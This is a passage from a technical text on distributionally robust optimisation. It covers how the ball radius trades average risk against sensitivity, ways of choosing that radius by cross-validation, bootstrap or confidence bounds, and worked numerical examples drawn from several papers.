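Ordinary training minimizes the average risk R, so the slope of R is zero at the parameters it chooses. A small step of size t away from them raises R only in proportion to t². The sensitivity generally has a non-zero slope at the same point, so a step in the right direction lowers it in proportion to t. A small enough radius δ therefore lowers the sensitivity by more than it raises the average risk.

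The regression problem from the previous section shows both effects exactly. A quantity is 0 in 90% of cases and 10 in the other 10%, and a model predicts one number under squared loss. Until the sensitivity reaches zero, the robust prediction is 1 + 3√δ, which gives average risk R = 9 + 9δ and sensitivity σ = 24 − 18√δ.

| δ | Prediction | Average risk | Sensitivity | Rise in average risk | Fall in sensitivity |
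|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 24 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 9.09 | 22.2 | 1% | 7.5% |
| 0.04 | 1.6 | 9.36 | 20.4 | 4% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 11.25 | 15 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 18 | 6 | 100% | 75% |

Hu and colleagues advise increasing δ during training to reduce sensitivity "at the expense of a slight increase of the risk". In this example, the increase in risk is slight at δ = 0.01 but not at δ = 1.

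Gotoh and colleagues, in their paper on calibration, turn this reasoning into a theorem about performance on new data. Their Theorem 6.1 uses the penalised form, with its parameter β, and concerns rewards to be maximised. For a loss, let H be the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and let c be the covariance between the loss and its gradient, both at the parameters that minimise the true average risk. Define K = cᵀH⁻¹c. Relative to ordinary training on n examples, robust training then changes the mean and variance of the loss on a new example by

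change in mean = β²K/(2f''(1)²) − βJ/(2n) + smaller terms

change in variance = −2βK/f''(1) + a term of order β/n + smaller terms

K is never negative, and it is large when small changes in the parameters can reduce the spread of the losses without raising their average much. The constant J, which the paper writes as ρ, comes from sampling error and matters only for small samples.

To translate the theorem to the radius, substitute β ≈ √(2δ f''(1))/σ. With the Pearson divergence and a large sample, this gives

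average risk rises by about δK/(2σ²)

sensitivity falls by about √δ K/σ²

In the regression example K/σ² is 18, which gives the 9δ and 18√δ above. Dividing the first line by the second shows that, over the whole reduction, average risk rises by √δ/2 per unit of sensitivity removed. That is half the increase the modeller was willing to accept, because the first reductions add almost nothing to average risk and only the last adds the full √δ per unit.

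In the same paper, Gotoh and colleagues find this pattern in two data sets with a KL penalty. For a portfolio of ten assets chosen from 50 months of returns, β = 3 reduced the estimated variance on new data by 42% (a 24% cut in the standard deviation) and the expected utility by only 0.07%. For logistic regression on breast cancer data, β = 0.4 reduced the variance by almost 40% and kept the average about the same as in ordinary training.

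Small changes sacrifice little accuracy, but they are not always available. A modeller who must choose between A and B sees no change until the accuracy loss reaches 0.146. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026), a planning study that ranks possible placements, reports similar behaviour. Below a radius of 0.2 on its scale, the ranking does not change and the planner gains no robustness. Above 0.5, further gains require much larger sacrifices in placement quality. The full 18% gain in robustness lowers placement quality under the original scenario weights by 10.7%, but most of that gain can be had with a loss of less than 3%.

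### When robustness looks expensive

In their paper on robustness measures, Gotoh and colleagues argue that the frequent criticism of distributionally robust methods as too conservative is difficult to assess when papers report only the expected cost, because the benefit then goes unmeasured. They treat the method as a way to trace the trade-off between performance and robustness. For most ambiguity sets, the solutions are only nearly Pareto-optimal, because splitting worst-case risk into average risk and sensitivity leaves out higher-order terms. They recommend using the trade-off frontier to choose the radius and to identify problems in which robustness greatly reduces performance.

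In the paper's example of a problem where robustness is expensive, a retailer must order stock before knowing the demand. At a Pearson radius of 0.228, the sensitivity falls from 211 to 190, about 10% (the paper prints 7.7%), and the expected profit falls from 13.2 to 10.3, or 22%.

The percentages make this trade look worse than it is. The retailer gives up 2.9 in expected profit to reduce sensitivity by 21, a rate of 0.14, close to the rate between classifiers A and B. The 22% loss is large mainly because expected profit is small compared with its spread. Adding a fixed income of 100 would leave the trade unchanged for every choice, but the loss would be about 3% of expected profit. The exchange rate between R and σ is a safer guide than percentage changes, at least when the average is close to zero.

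Gotoh and colleagues suggest changing the problem when the frontier is steep. If the retailer pays in advance for the right to return unsold stock, it loses less when demand is low. For an order of 44 items, such a contract lowers the sensitivity from 186 to 178 and leaves the expected cost at −3.3, assuming that the supplier charges only the contract's expected value. For a classifier, the equivalent change would be to get better data on its worst group. If new data reduced A's error rate on the third group from 0.40 to 0.30, its average risk would fall to 0.095 and its sensitivity to 0.079. No choice of radius could achieve both reductions with the old data.

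### Small samples and optimistic models

In the breast cancer example, a smaller penalty parameter, β = 0.2, improved the average log-likelihood by 1.1% and cut the variance by 33%. The exchange argument rules out such an improvement on the training data, but the term −βJ/(2n) makes it possible on new data. Parameters estimated from n examples scatter around their large-sample values with a variance proportional to 1/n. Because the average risk curves upwards around its minimum, this scatter raises the expected loss. Robust training can change both the scatter and the curvature. If the net effect is to lower the expected loss, J is positive, and for a small enough β the reduction βJ/(2n) exceeds the increase β²K/(2f''(1)²).

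The benefit disappears quickly as n grows. For the Pearson divergence, the change in average risk is about

δK/(2σ²) − √δ J/(nσ)

This is lowest at √δ = Jσ/(nK), where the improvement over ordinary training is J²/(2n²K). The best radius δ for the average and the improvement therefore both shrink like 1/n², faster than the radius of a confidence ball, which shrinks like 1/n.

If J is negative, robust training makes the average worse at every radius, and the modeller can improve it only with an optimistic model, which uses the most favourable distribution in place of the worst. This makes β negative, so the modeller minimises R − √δ σ, which gives sensitivity a negative weight. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) study such models in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample* (SAA, sample average approximation, is the operations research name for ordinary training). They prove that whenever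 J is not zero, some robust or optimistic solution has a better expected result on new data than ordinary training.

J is negative in the regression example. The robust prediction depends on the sample's share of tens through both the sample's mean and its standard deviation, so it varies more from sample to sample than the ordinary prediction. With 100 observations, the best weight on sensitivity is about −0.013. It lowers the average loss on new data from 9.09 by about 0.0016, or 0.02%, and raises the sensitivity by 1%.

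Gotoh and colleagues report a larger gain in an inventory simulation with 30 observations of demand, where the best optimistic order earned 193 on average, compared with 189 for the ordinary order. But they also prove that, near β = 0, optimistic solutions are always more sensitive than ordinary ones. On the training data, an optimistic model also has a higher average loss, because ordinary training already minimizes that loss. The modeller also has to estimate whether β should be positive or negative, and a wrong sign can increase sensitivity and worsen the average. In the simulation, estimates from 15 observations had the right sign only 49% of the time, and estimates from 30 observations had it 88% of the time.

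These gains are consistent with Lam's theorem that no method in a broad class, including robust and optimistic training, beats ordinary training on average in the large-sample limit. The gains are of order 1/n², so they vanish in that limit even when multiplied by n. (The printed formula for the improvement is too large by a factor of two, but its rate is right.) A slightly better average is therefore a weak reason to use a robust method. The reduction in sensitivity is a stronger reason because it remains when n is large.

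### Where the theory stops

Theorem 6.1 assumes a smooth, strictly concave reward, or equivalently a smooth, strictly convex loss. Logistic regression usually meets this condition, while neural networks and the 0-1 loss do not. The theorem is also an expansion around β = 0, and Gotoh and colleagues state that it has no implications for large β. In their experiments, the average worsened faster and the variance fell more slowly as β grew. The exchange argument needs neither smoothness nor convexity, but it gives only the direction of the trade and bounds on its rate, and does not establish that a small initial increase in robustness worsens the average only slightly.

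Both arguments are of little use for a model flexible enough to fit every training example. R and σ are then both zero on the training data, so the frontier shrinks to a single point, and every radius leads to that point. K is also zero, because losses that are all zero have zero covariance with any variable.

Many parameter settings may fit the data perfectly. The results of Zhai and colleagues discussed above show that the radius has no influence on which of them training finds for linear models under squared loss, and almost no influence for very wide networks. In one example, they trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, training with fixed group weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters, despite the imbalance between the two digits.

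Regularisation can restore the trade-off if it is strong enough to worsen the training fit noticeably. The training losses then differ between groups again, and the radius affects which group the model fits better. But the penalty on the parameters and the radius both sacrifice accuracy for robustness. To measure how much accuracy is lost to the radius alone, the modeller has to compare the robust model with an ordinary one trained under the same penalty.

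## Choosing the radius by cross-validation

The exchange argument shows whether average risk and sensitivity rise or fall as the radius grows, but not how much each radius reduces accuracy for a given model and dataset. Cross-validation measures this reduction. The modeller splits the data into parts called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until each fold has been the test set once.

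Hu and colleagues suggest choosing δ by cross-validation, using held-out data to estimate R and σ and adjusting δ until the balance between them suits the user's purpose. They propose this in a discussion paragraph after their experiments and did not test it. In the experiments, they fix δ at 0.5 and use five-fold cross-validation only to choose the strength of the regularisation penalty. The discussion paragraph gives no grid of radii and no rule for the final choice, so the procedure below supplies both.

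### The procedure

1. Fix the groups and a grid of radii that includes zero.
2. Split each group separately into K folds, so that every fold has the same group shares as the whole data set.
3. For each radius and each fold, train on the other K − 1 folds by minimising the group-level worst-case risk of the surrogate loss.
4. Count each model's errors on the fold left out, group by group. Add the counts over the folds and divide by the group sizes to get the held-out error rates R̂_z.
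5. Compute R̂ = Σ p_z R̂_z and the sensitivity σ̂ from these rates, with the bias correction derived below.
6. Plot the pair (σ̂, R̂) for every radius.
7. Choose a radius by a rule stated before looking at the plot.
8. Retrain on all the data at that radius, and measure the final model on test data that played no part in the choice.

The worst-case risk multiplies sensitivity by √δ, so it makes sense to space the grid roughly evenly in √δ. If the smallest group has share p, raising the radius above 1/p − 1 doesn't change the worst-case risk, because the adversary can already put all the weight on any one group. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a reasonable grid is 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.16, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 9.

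Step 4 uses the 0-1 loss because the frontier for cross-entropy can differ from the frontier for errors. The sensitivity has to be computed over groups, since sensitivity over single examples would provide no information beyond accuracy.

Two rules are suitable for step 7. One is a cap on lost accuracy: among the radii whose R̂ exceeds the value at δ = 0 by no more than a stated amount, take the one with the lowest σ̂. The other is a fixed evaluation radius: score every model by R̂ + √δ_eval σ̂, with the same δ_eval for all of them, and take the lowest score. (If this radius is above the limit for the split, the exact worst-case risk replaces the formula.) Suppose that training returns classifier A at small radii and classifier B at larger ones. With exact estimates, the scores would be:

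| Training radius | Model | R | σ | Worst case at its own radius | Worst case at δ_eval = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.158 |
| 0.01 | A | 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.116 | 0.158 |
| 0.04 | B | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.122 | 0.131 |
| 0.25 | B | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| 1 | B | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.131 |

An evaluation radius of 0.25, which allows the third group's share to rise from 10% to 25%, selects B. A cap of 1 percentage point on lost accuracy selects A, because B loses 1.1 points, while a cap of 1.5 points selects B. A small change in the cap can change the choice, which is a good reason to fix the cap in advance.

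The training radius that gives the lowest held-out worst-case risk at the evaluation radius δ_eval may differ from δ_eval, because training uses a surrogate loss and a finite sample. Training at δ_eval would be the best choice if the model were evaluated on the training data with the same loss.

Small validation sets make either rule unreliable. A and B differ by 0.011 in average error. With 500 held-out examples, the standard error of this difference is at least 0.010, even if the two models disagree on as few examples as their group error rates allow. Applying a one-point cap with any confidence would take several thousand examples.

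### How the weights enter the gradient

Step 3 needs the gradient of the worst-case risk at every training step. The gradient of the sensitivity is

∇σ = (1/σ) Σ p_z (R_z − R) ∇R_z

because the terms in ∇R cancel. Adding √δ times this to ∇R gives

∇(R + √δ σ) = Σ p_z w*_z ∇R_z, with w*_z = 1 + √δ (R_z − R)/σ

Each training step computes the groups' average losses, turns them into weights, multiplies every example's gradient by its group's weight and updates the parameters as usual. During training, R_z is the group's surrogate loss, so the weights can differ from those the error rates would give. At the larger radii on the grid, some weights may be negative, and the modeller then needs the clipped version.

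The weights depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between group losses, not their absolute sizes. If we treat the error rates as the training losses, classifier A's weights at δ = 0.5 are 0.63, 1.30 and 2.97. Classifier B's are almost the same, at 0.63, 1.33 and 2.95, although its worst group is only 8 percentage points above its average, compared with 30 for A. The adversary uses the whole radius whenever the group losses differ, so when the groups are nearly equal, noise in their losses can shift the weights from one group to another. This is worse when the weights are computed from a small batch with few examples of the rare group. A running average of the group losses makes the weights steadier.

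### Two scores that choose badly

Scoring each model by the quantity its training minimised, the worst-case risk at its own training radius, favours a radius of zero. For any given model the worst-case risk never falls as δ grows, so the lowest value that any model can reach never falls either. In the table, the score rises from 0.105 to 0.146 as the radius goes from 0 to 1, although B is much more robust. On held-out data, a positive radius could score better than a radius of zero only if robust training lowered the average risk by more than √δ σ, which is unlikely unless the sample is very small. The score works for comparing models trained at the same radius, for example with different regularisation penalties.

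Practitioners usually choose other machine learning settings by average held-out loss. Applied to the radius, this method ignores robustness, so it selects a positive radius only when robust training happens to reduce the effect of sampling error. The breast cancer and portfolio examples in Gotoh and colleagues' paper on calibration show what the method misses, although the parameter chosen in both is the penalty β, not a radius.

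The breast cancer data contain 569 cases with ten covariates, and the average log-likelihood over 25 resampled data sets is highest at β = 0.2. Choosing β by the average alone would miss the larger reduction in variance at β = 0.4, which is almost 40%, compared with 33% at β = 0.2.

The portfolio example has only 50 monthly returns, from 1968 to 1972. Even with so little data, robustness does not improve average utility, which is highest at β = 0 across 50 resampled data sets. The usual rule therefore selects no robustness, even though β = 3 would cut variance by 42% and lower expected utility by only 0.07%.

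The 0.07% loss in utility makes the robust portfolio look slightly better than it is. The utility is −exp(−return), which stays close to −1 if monthly returns enter as fractions, so a 0.07% loss is equivalent to losing about 0.07 percentage points of return a month, or 0.8 points a year. That is not negligible, though many investors would accept it for a 24% lower standard deviation.

### Estimating the frontier with the bootstrap

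Gotoh and colleagues estimate the mean and variance on new data with the bootstrap, a method that imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the existing one. For a loss, their algorithm is:

1. Draw n examples with replacement from the n examples in the data set.
2. Train the robust model on this sample for every β on a grid.
3. Evaluate each trained model on the original data set, and record the mean m_j(β) and the variance v_j(β) of its loss.
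4. Repeat these steps for k bootstrap samples.
5. For each β, average the k means to get μ(β), and compute the variance as

 (1/k) Σ v_j(β) + (1/(k − 1)) Σ (m_j(β) − μ(β))²

6. Plot the mean against the variance and choose β from the curve.

The first term in the variance comes from differences between examples, and the second comes from differences between models trained on different samples. A robust method may reduce both terms.

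Gotoh and colleagues test the method by simulating a seller who must order stock before knowing demand, with 10, 30 or 50 past observations of demand. Because they know the true distribution, they can compare the bootstrap curve with actual performance on new data. After they rescale both curves to the same height and width, the match improves as the sample grows. They argue that only the shape matters, since doubling a curve in both directions leaves the relative trade-offs unchanged. This is true for a choice based on relative trade-offs, but a cap on lost accuracy is an absolute amount, so using one also requires the right scale.

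For the portfolio, they judge a β between 2 and 5 reasonable, because beyond 5 the variance falls more slowly and the loss in average utility grows. Standard confidence levels would put β between 55 and 63, at the very conservative end of the curve. They then test the portfolios on three later 50-month periods. In all three, average utility and variance both fall as β increases, as the bootstrap predicted. For the breast cancer data, they train on 285 cases with three covariates and test on the other 284. The bootstrap curve again points to values of β that do well on the test cases.

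The algorithm can underestimate a model's error, which matters more for flexible models than for these examples. A bootstrap sample contains on average about 63% of the distinct original examples, so when step 3 evaluates the model on the original data, the model has already seen most of the test examples. A model that memorises its training data and errs on 20% of new examples would appear to err on only about 7%. Evaluating each model only on the examples missing from its own sample corrects this. For the group-level problem, the modeller would also resample within each group and record group error rates.

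### Correcting the estimated sensitivity

Sampling error makes group error rates look more unequal than they are. Even if a classifier has exactly the same error rate on every group, its measured rates will differ by chance, and the plug-in estimate

σ̂² = Σ p_z (R̂_z − R̂)²

will be positive. Hu and colleagues estimate worst-case risk by reweighting the held-out errors directly, without a correction. That estimate has the same upward bias, since the adversary also exploits chance differences.

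To find the size of the bias, suppose that R̂_z has mean R_z and variance v_z, that the estimates for different groups are independent, and that the shares p_z are fixed. The plug-in estimate can be rewritten as Σ p_z R̂_z² − R̂². Sampling error raises the expected value of the first term by Σ p_z v_z. It raises the expected value of R̂² by the variance of R̂, which is Σ p_z² v_z. The difference is the bias:

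E[σ̂²] = σ² + Σ p_z (1 − p_z) v_z

For the 0-1 loss, v_z = R_z(1 − R_z)/n_z, where n_z is the number of held-out examples in the group. Classifier B has error rates of 0.10, 0.13 and 0.20. With 500 held-out examples, its groups contribute 350, 100 and 50, so the bias is

0.21 × 0.09/350 + 0.16 × 0.1131/100 + 0.09 × 0.16/50 = 0.00052

The true σ² is 0.00092, so the expected plug-in value is about 0.00145. Its square root is 0.038, a quarter more than the true sensitivity of 0.030. The smallest group causes more than half of the bias.

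The modeller does not know R_z, but R̂_z(1 − R̂_z)/(n_z − 1) is an unbiased estimate of v_z. Subtracting the estimated bias gives

σ̂²_corrected = Σ p_z (R̂_z − R̂)² − Σ p_z (1 − p_z) R̂_z(1 − R̂_z)/(n_z − 1)

For other losses, the sample variance of the loss within the group, divided by n_z, replaces R̂_z(1 − R̂_z)/(n_z − 1). Suppose B makes 35, 13 and 12 errors on the three groups. Its measured error rates are 0.10, 0.13 and 0.24, and the plug-in value is 0.00174. The correction subtracts 0.00057, which lowers the estimated sensitivity from 0.042 to 0.034.

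The corrected square can be negative when the groups' error rates are nearly equal, and the modeller should then treat the sensitivity as zero. The correction does not remove the noise in the estimate. B's third group has only 50 held-out examples, so its measured error rate has a standard error of 0.057, while its true error rate differs from the average by 0.084.

The bias is only about 3% of A's sensitivity, so leaving it in makes the robust model look worse by comparison and raises the evaluation radius at which A and B tie from 0.021 to about 0.024. This change is small, but the bias grows with the number of groups. When S groups all have the same error rate R, and the held-out examples follow the group shares, the expected plug-in value is (S − 1)R(1 − R)/n. With 20 groups, an error rate of 11.6% on each and 500 examples, the square root of this is 0.062. The modeller would see a sensitivity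 twice that of B in a classifier with the same error rate on every group.

The same formula explains why step 4 pools the errors from all folds before computing σ̂. If the modeller computed σ̂² separately on five folds of 100 examples and averaged the results, the bias for B would be five times as large, and the estimated sensitivity would be about 0.059. Pooling has the smaller drawback that it averages over K slightly different models, so it can hide differences between groups that vary from one training run to the next.

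### How far to trust the folds

Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, call cross-validation the most popular way to set the radius in practice, but warn that common versions can be inconsistent, meaning that they may fail to identify the best decision however much data there is. In multivariate regression, neither a single held-out set nor leaving out one example at a time guarantees consistency. For k-fold cross-validation, they require k/n → 1 and n − k → ∞, and they doubt that the usual k = 5 is always appropriate. But k in this condition seems to be the number of held-out examples, because using almost as many folds as examples would be close to the leave-one-out method they criticise.

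On this reading, nearly all the data must go to testing. If two models both approach the best one as data accumulate, and one of them has superfluous parameters, their average losses after training on m examples typically differ by order 1/m. Their losses on a single test example differ by about 1/√m, so a comparison over v test examples has noise of order 1/√(mv). The noise is smaller than the difference only if v is much larger than m. Five-fold cross-validation doesn't meet this condition, because it tests on only a quarter as many examples as it trains on.

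The warning matters more for choosing which variables to include in a model than for choosing a radius. Neighbouring radii usually produce similar models, so picking the wrong one does little harm.

Cross-validation also understates the final model's performance, because each training run uses only part of the data. For models that are linear in their parameters, with a fixed radius and a suitably shrinking penalty, Hu and colleagues prove that the excess group-level worst-case risk falls at least as fast as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of training examples. If it fell only at that rate, training on 80% of the data would increase the excess by about 6%. If the radius is meant to cover sampling error and so shrinks like 1/n, the modeller should multiply the δ chosen by five-fold cross-validation by 0.8 before training the final model on all the data.

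### Ordinary folds contain no shift

Suppose two manufacturers train a speech classifier on identical recordings. One will sell its device in the market where the recordings were made, and the other in a region where half the customers have the rarer accent. Cross-validation gives both the same plot, which estimates how much each radius raises average risk and reduces sensitivity. But the amount of shift to expect depends on the future market, and the recordings contain no information about that, so each manufacturer has to use other information to set the cap or the evaluation radius.

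A fold is informative only if it differs from the training data in some way not captured by the held-out error rates for each group. Changing only the group shares adds no information, because the modeller can already use those error rates to compute the risk under any new mix, Σ q_z R̂_z.

One such difference is that the model will have to act in a particular situation. Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2020), in *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information*, study decisions that depend on covariates, such as how much of a product to order given recent web searches for it. They fit a regression that predicts the outcome, add its past errors to the current prediction to obtain a set of scenarios, and put a ball around those scenarios. They compare three ways of choosing the radius with K folds:

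- The first ignores the covariates. It finds a robust decision from the outcomes outside the fold and scores it by its average cost on the outcomes in the fold.
- The second fits the regression outside the fold, makes decisions for a sample of covariate values from the fold, and averages their costs on the fold's outcomes.
- The third chooses a separate radius for each new covariate value x. It fits another regression inside the fold and uses this to simulate outcomes at x, on which it scores the decisions.

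As printed, the second method scores a decision made for one covariate value on all the outcomes in the fold, including those that occurred at quite different values. It therefore penalises decisions for being well adapted to their own covariate values. The third method avoids this problem, but it must fit its extra regression to the few examples in one fold.

Kannan and colleagues tested the methods on simulated portfolios of ten assets whose returns depended on three covariates, using five folds and 28 candidate radii. They mostly used Wasserstein balls. The second method beat the first in nearly all settings, especially with many covariates and few observations. The third did better than the second with more covariates and larger samples. When the regression assumed a linear relation but the true one was quadratic, the second method gave worse decisions at large sample sizes than using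 no ball, while the third still gave better ones. A ball based on the Hellinger distance, which is an f-divergence, helped little with few covariates and moderately with many.

All three methods score a radius by average cost alone, so they protect against sampling and regression errors. A modeller concerned about a change of population could keep the same folds and replace the average cost with R̂ + √δ_eval σ̂.

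### Folds that imitate a shift

Jo and colleagues build folds that differ from the training data within each group. They tune ε, the radius of the Wasserstein balls within groups in their hierarchical method, not δ.

They use t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep similar items close together, to reduce the neural network's internal representation of each training image to a single number. Within each group, they rank the images by this number and cut the ranking into fifths. They validate on the top fifth and then on the bottom fifth, each time training on the other 80% of the images. They choose the ε with the highest accuracy on the minority group over these splits. Among waterbirds photographed on land, long-beaked birds dominate one end of the ranking and short-beaked birds the other, so the validation birds look different from most of the training birds.

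Training cycles through three updates. The algorithm moves an image's representation a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back if it has left the ball. It then raises the weight of the image's group according to the resulting loss, and updates the network. The objective is an upper bound on the true worst-case risk, because some of the altered representations may not correspond to any possible image. A convergence proof applies when the representation is fixed and the loss is convex in the parameters, so it does not cover training the whole network.

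To test the method, Jo and colleagues made the minority group differ between training and test in three standard data sets. In Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, they rotated the minority group's test images by 90 degrees. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, the blond men had no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs, for Group DRO and the hierarchical method.

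| Data set | Group DRO, worst group | Hierarchical, worst group | Group DRO, average | Hierarchical, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, original | 73.1 | 73.6 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| Colored MNIST, shifted | 65.9 | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| Waterbirds, original | 90.6 | 90.8 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| Waterbirds, labels corrected | 94.1 | 95.1 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| Waterbirds, shifted | 91.7 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 94.6 |
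| CelebA, original | 89.3 | 90.4 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| CelebA, shifted | 59.8 | 72.1 | 92.4 | 91.3 |

Waterbirds looks easier after the shift only because three landbird species are mislabeled as waterbirds in the original data. With those labels corrected, the shift lowers worst-group accuracy for both methods, as expected.

The largest gain is on CelebA, where the hierarchical method is 12 points better on the worst group but 1.1 points worse on average. The original test set has only 180 blond men, few of them with glasses, so this result probably depends on a few photographs. On Colored MNIST the gain is 5.9 points, but Group DRO's results there have a standard deviation of 8.2 points between runs.

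An unshifted test set can also be misleading on CelebA. PDE, a method that starts from a balanced subset of the data and gradually adds the rest, had the best worst-group accuracy on the original version, at 91.0%, so a modeller who relied on ordinary held-out data would have chosen it. On the shifted version, its worst-group accuracy fell to 56.3%, the second lowest of the five methods tested.

These results support the hierarchical method more than the folds. Jo and colleagues never compare their folds with ordinary ones, so the gains may come entirely from the balls within groups. They report that the method works well over a broad range of ε, so how ε is chosen may matter little. Their grid has eight positive values and no zero, so the procedure could not have selected zero, which would mean no protection within groups. The procedure also maximises minority accuracy without limiting the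 loss of average accuracy. The cap from step 7 would add that limit.

The minority groups are also very small. The standard Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land, so each extreme fifth holds about 11 of them, and classifying one bird differently changes the measured accuracy on that group by about 9 percentage points.

Folds of this kind cannot calibrate an f-divergence ball within a group. The validation fifth shares no examples with the training images, so no reweighting of the training images can produce it at any radius. No fold can contain a feature that is missing from the data, either. There were no blond men in glasses to hold out, so the CelebA folds could only test the model on other differences between the men, on the assumption that these were a fair substitute.

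## Setting the radius without cross-validation

Cross-validation measures how much each radius reduces accuracy, but the modeller still has to decide how much protection is enough. Several rules instead derive the radius from a stated requirement, such as a bound that holds with a given probability, protection for every subpopulation above a certain size, or a worst-case risk below a target. With 1,000 examples, these requirements can lead to Pearson radii as small as 0.0027 or as large as 9.

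### An upper confidence bound on the average risk

Suppose that the test data will come from the same distribution as the sample, and that the modeller wants the worst-case risk to exceed the true average risk with 95% probability. Take one fixed model, with mean loss R̂ and standard deviation s on n examples that played no part in its training. The error in R̂ is approximately normal with standard deviation s/√n, so the usual one-sided 95% limit is

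R̂ + 1.645 s/√n

The worst-case risk over a Pearson ball around the sample is R̂ + √δ s. The two agree when √δ = 1.645/√n, which gives

δ = 2.71/n

or 0.0027 at n = 1,000. In Duchi and Namkoong's notation, this is ρ = 1.35. If classifier A shows its true error rate of 0.105 on the sample, its loss has a standard deviation of 0.307 over examples, and the bound is 0.105 + 0.052 × 0.307 = 0.121.

The standard deviation has to be taken over single examples, because sampling error affects each example separately. A group-level ball of the same radius would use the standard deviation over groups, which is 0.106 for classifier A and 0.030 for classifier B. Its bound would then fall below the true average risk about 28% of the time for A and 44% of the time for B.

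The bound also fails for a model that makes no errors in the sample. Its average risk and s are both zero, so its worst-case risk is zero at every radius. But a classifier with a true error rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of making no errors on 1,000 examples.

For a fixed model, the ball reproduces a textbook confidence limit. It is more useful in training, because minimising the limit favours models whose average risk can be estimated more precisely from the sample. In the regression example, training with a radius of 0.0027 raises the average risk by 0.27% and lowers the sensitivity by 3.9%. But when a learner chooses among many models, the bound must hold for all of them at once. For a list of 1,000 models, a Bonferroni correction raises the normal quantile from 1.645 to 3.89, which increases δ at n = 1,000 to 0.015.

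For infinite classes of models, Duchi and Namkoong prove that, with probability at least 1 − C₁e^(−ρ), the trained model's average risk is at most its worst-case risk plus C₂ρ/n. C₁ and C₂ depend on the loss and the class. Gotoh and colleagues object that such guarantees require a bounded objective, involve quantities that are hard to compute, and tend to be loose.

### Containing the true distribution

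Many papers instead choose the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with 95% probability. The worst-case risk then bounds the average risk of every model, so the bound needs no correction for training. But this requires a much larger ball. If the data fall into K categories, n times the Pearson divergence of the true distribution from the sample is approximately chi-squared with K − 1 degrees of freedom. At n = 1,000, the 95% radius is 0.017 for 10 categories and 0.123 for 100. For continuous data, no radius is large enough, because the ball contains only reweightings of the sample.

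The formula E_q[ℓ] = R + √D σ corr(w, ℓ) explains the difference. Let q be the true distribution and p the sample. With 100 categories, D is typically about 0.099, so √D is about 0.31. A fixed model's average loss is typically wrong by σ/√1,000, or about 0.03σ, so the correlation is only about 0.1 in size. Most of the sampling error moves probability between categories in ways that barely affect this model's average loss. The adversary can choose a distribution with the same divergence and a correlation of 1, so a ball large enough to contain the true distribution also guards against sampling errors perfectly correlated with the loss, which random sampling almost never produces.

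Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, computes the exact coverage of KL balls for populations with three to five categories and samples of 10 to 80. These balls use the divergence of the sample from the population, the reverse of the KL ball described earlier, but the two divergences agree to leading order at small radii. The usual chi-squared radius is slightly too small in small samples. With four or five equally likely categories and n = 10, a ball of that radius covers the population 92% of the time instead of 95%. By n = 80, its coverage is within one percent of the exact figure.

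The method of types, a counting argument that works at every sample size, gives a radius that is far too large. This radius is 2.5 to 5.5 times the exact one, and its ball contains the population distribution at least 99.99% of the time. With three categories and n = 80, the method gives a radius of 0.202, while the chi-squared radius is 0.037. Using the larger radius more than doubles the weight on sensitivity.

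The paper's main result also shows how the ball missing the population differs from a single model's bound failing. It splits the logarithm of the failure probability into two parts. One part measures how far the average composition of the failing samples is from the population. When the ball misses a population with equally likely categories, this part is zero because the samples deviate in all directions and their deviations cancel. For a population with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 12% of the total at n = 10 and 0.1% at n = 80. When a single model's bound fails, the samples consistently contain too few high-loss examples, and this part is 71% of the total for a bound that fails 5% of the time, according to the paper's large-sample formula.

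A ball can bound the average risk even if it has little or no chance of containing the population, a result that Balsubramani credits to Henry Lam. A modeller who needs only this bound can therefore use a smaller ball. Balsubramani also cites the result that the worst case over a KL ball of radius r is the least conservative estimate whose probability of underestimating the expected cost falls like e^(−rn). At r = 0.25 and n = 1,000, that probability would be around e^(−250). No one needs that much protection from sampling error, so a fixed radius of this size makes sense only as protection against a change of population.

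### Conventional confidence levels in a portfolio

The portfolio example in Gotoh and colleagues' paper on calibration shows how conservative a ball chosen to contain the true distribution can be. They set the radius of a KL ball using 90%, 95% and 99% confidence levels, and found that the penalty parameters β that give the same portfolios were 55, 58 and 63, far above the 2 to 5 that their bootstrap curve suggested. On later data, these portfolios had low variance but substantially lower expected utility.

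The three values are close together because the 50 monthly returns in the data act as 50 categories. A chi-squared variable with 49 degrees of freedom has a median of 48, a 90% point of 62 and a 99% point of 75. β grows roughly with the square root of the radius, so even a 50% confidence level would give a β of about 50. No sensible confidence level gives a β in the part of the curve that Gotoh and colleagues prefer.

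They call this kind of calibration "open loop", because the modeller fixes the level without regard to the data or the objective. They see no reason to expect it to perform well on new data. One can reply that confidence levels are meant to provide guarantees, not good average performance. Duchi and Namkoong, for example, choose ρ to guarantee a level of risk with a stated probability. An investor who has to report a bound that the true expected loss will rarely exceed needs to fix the confidence level in advance, because choosing it from a performance curve would undermine the guarantee.

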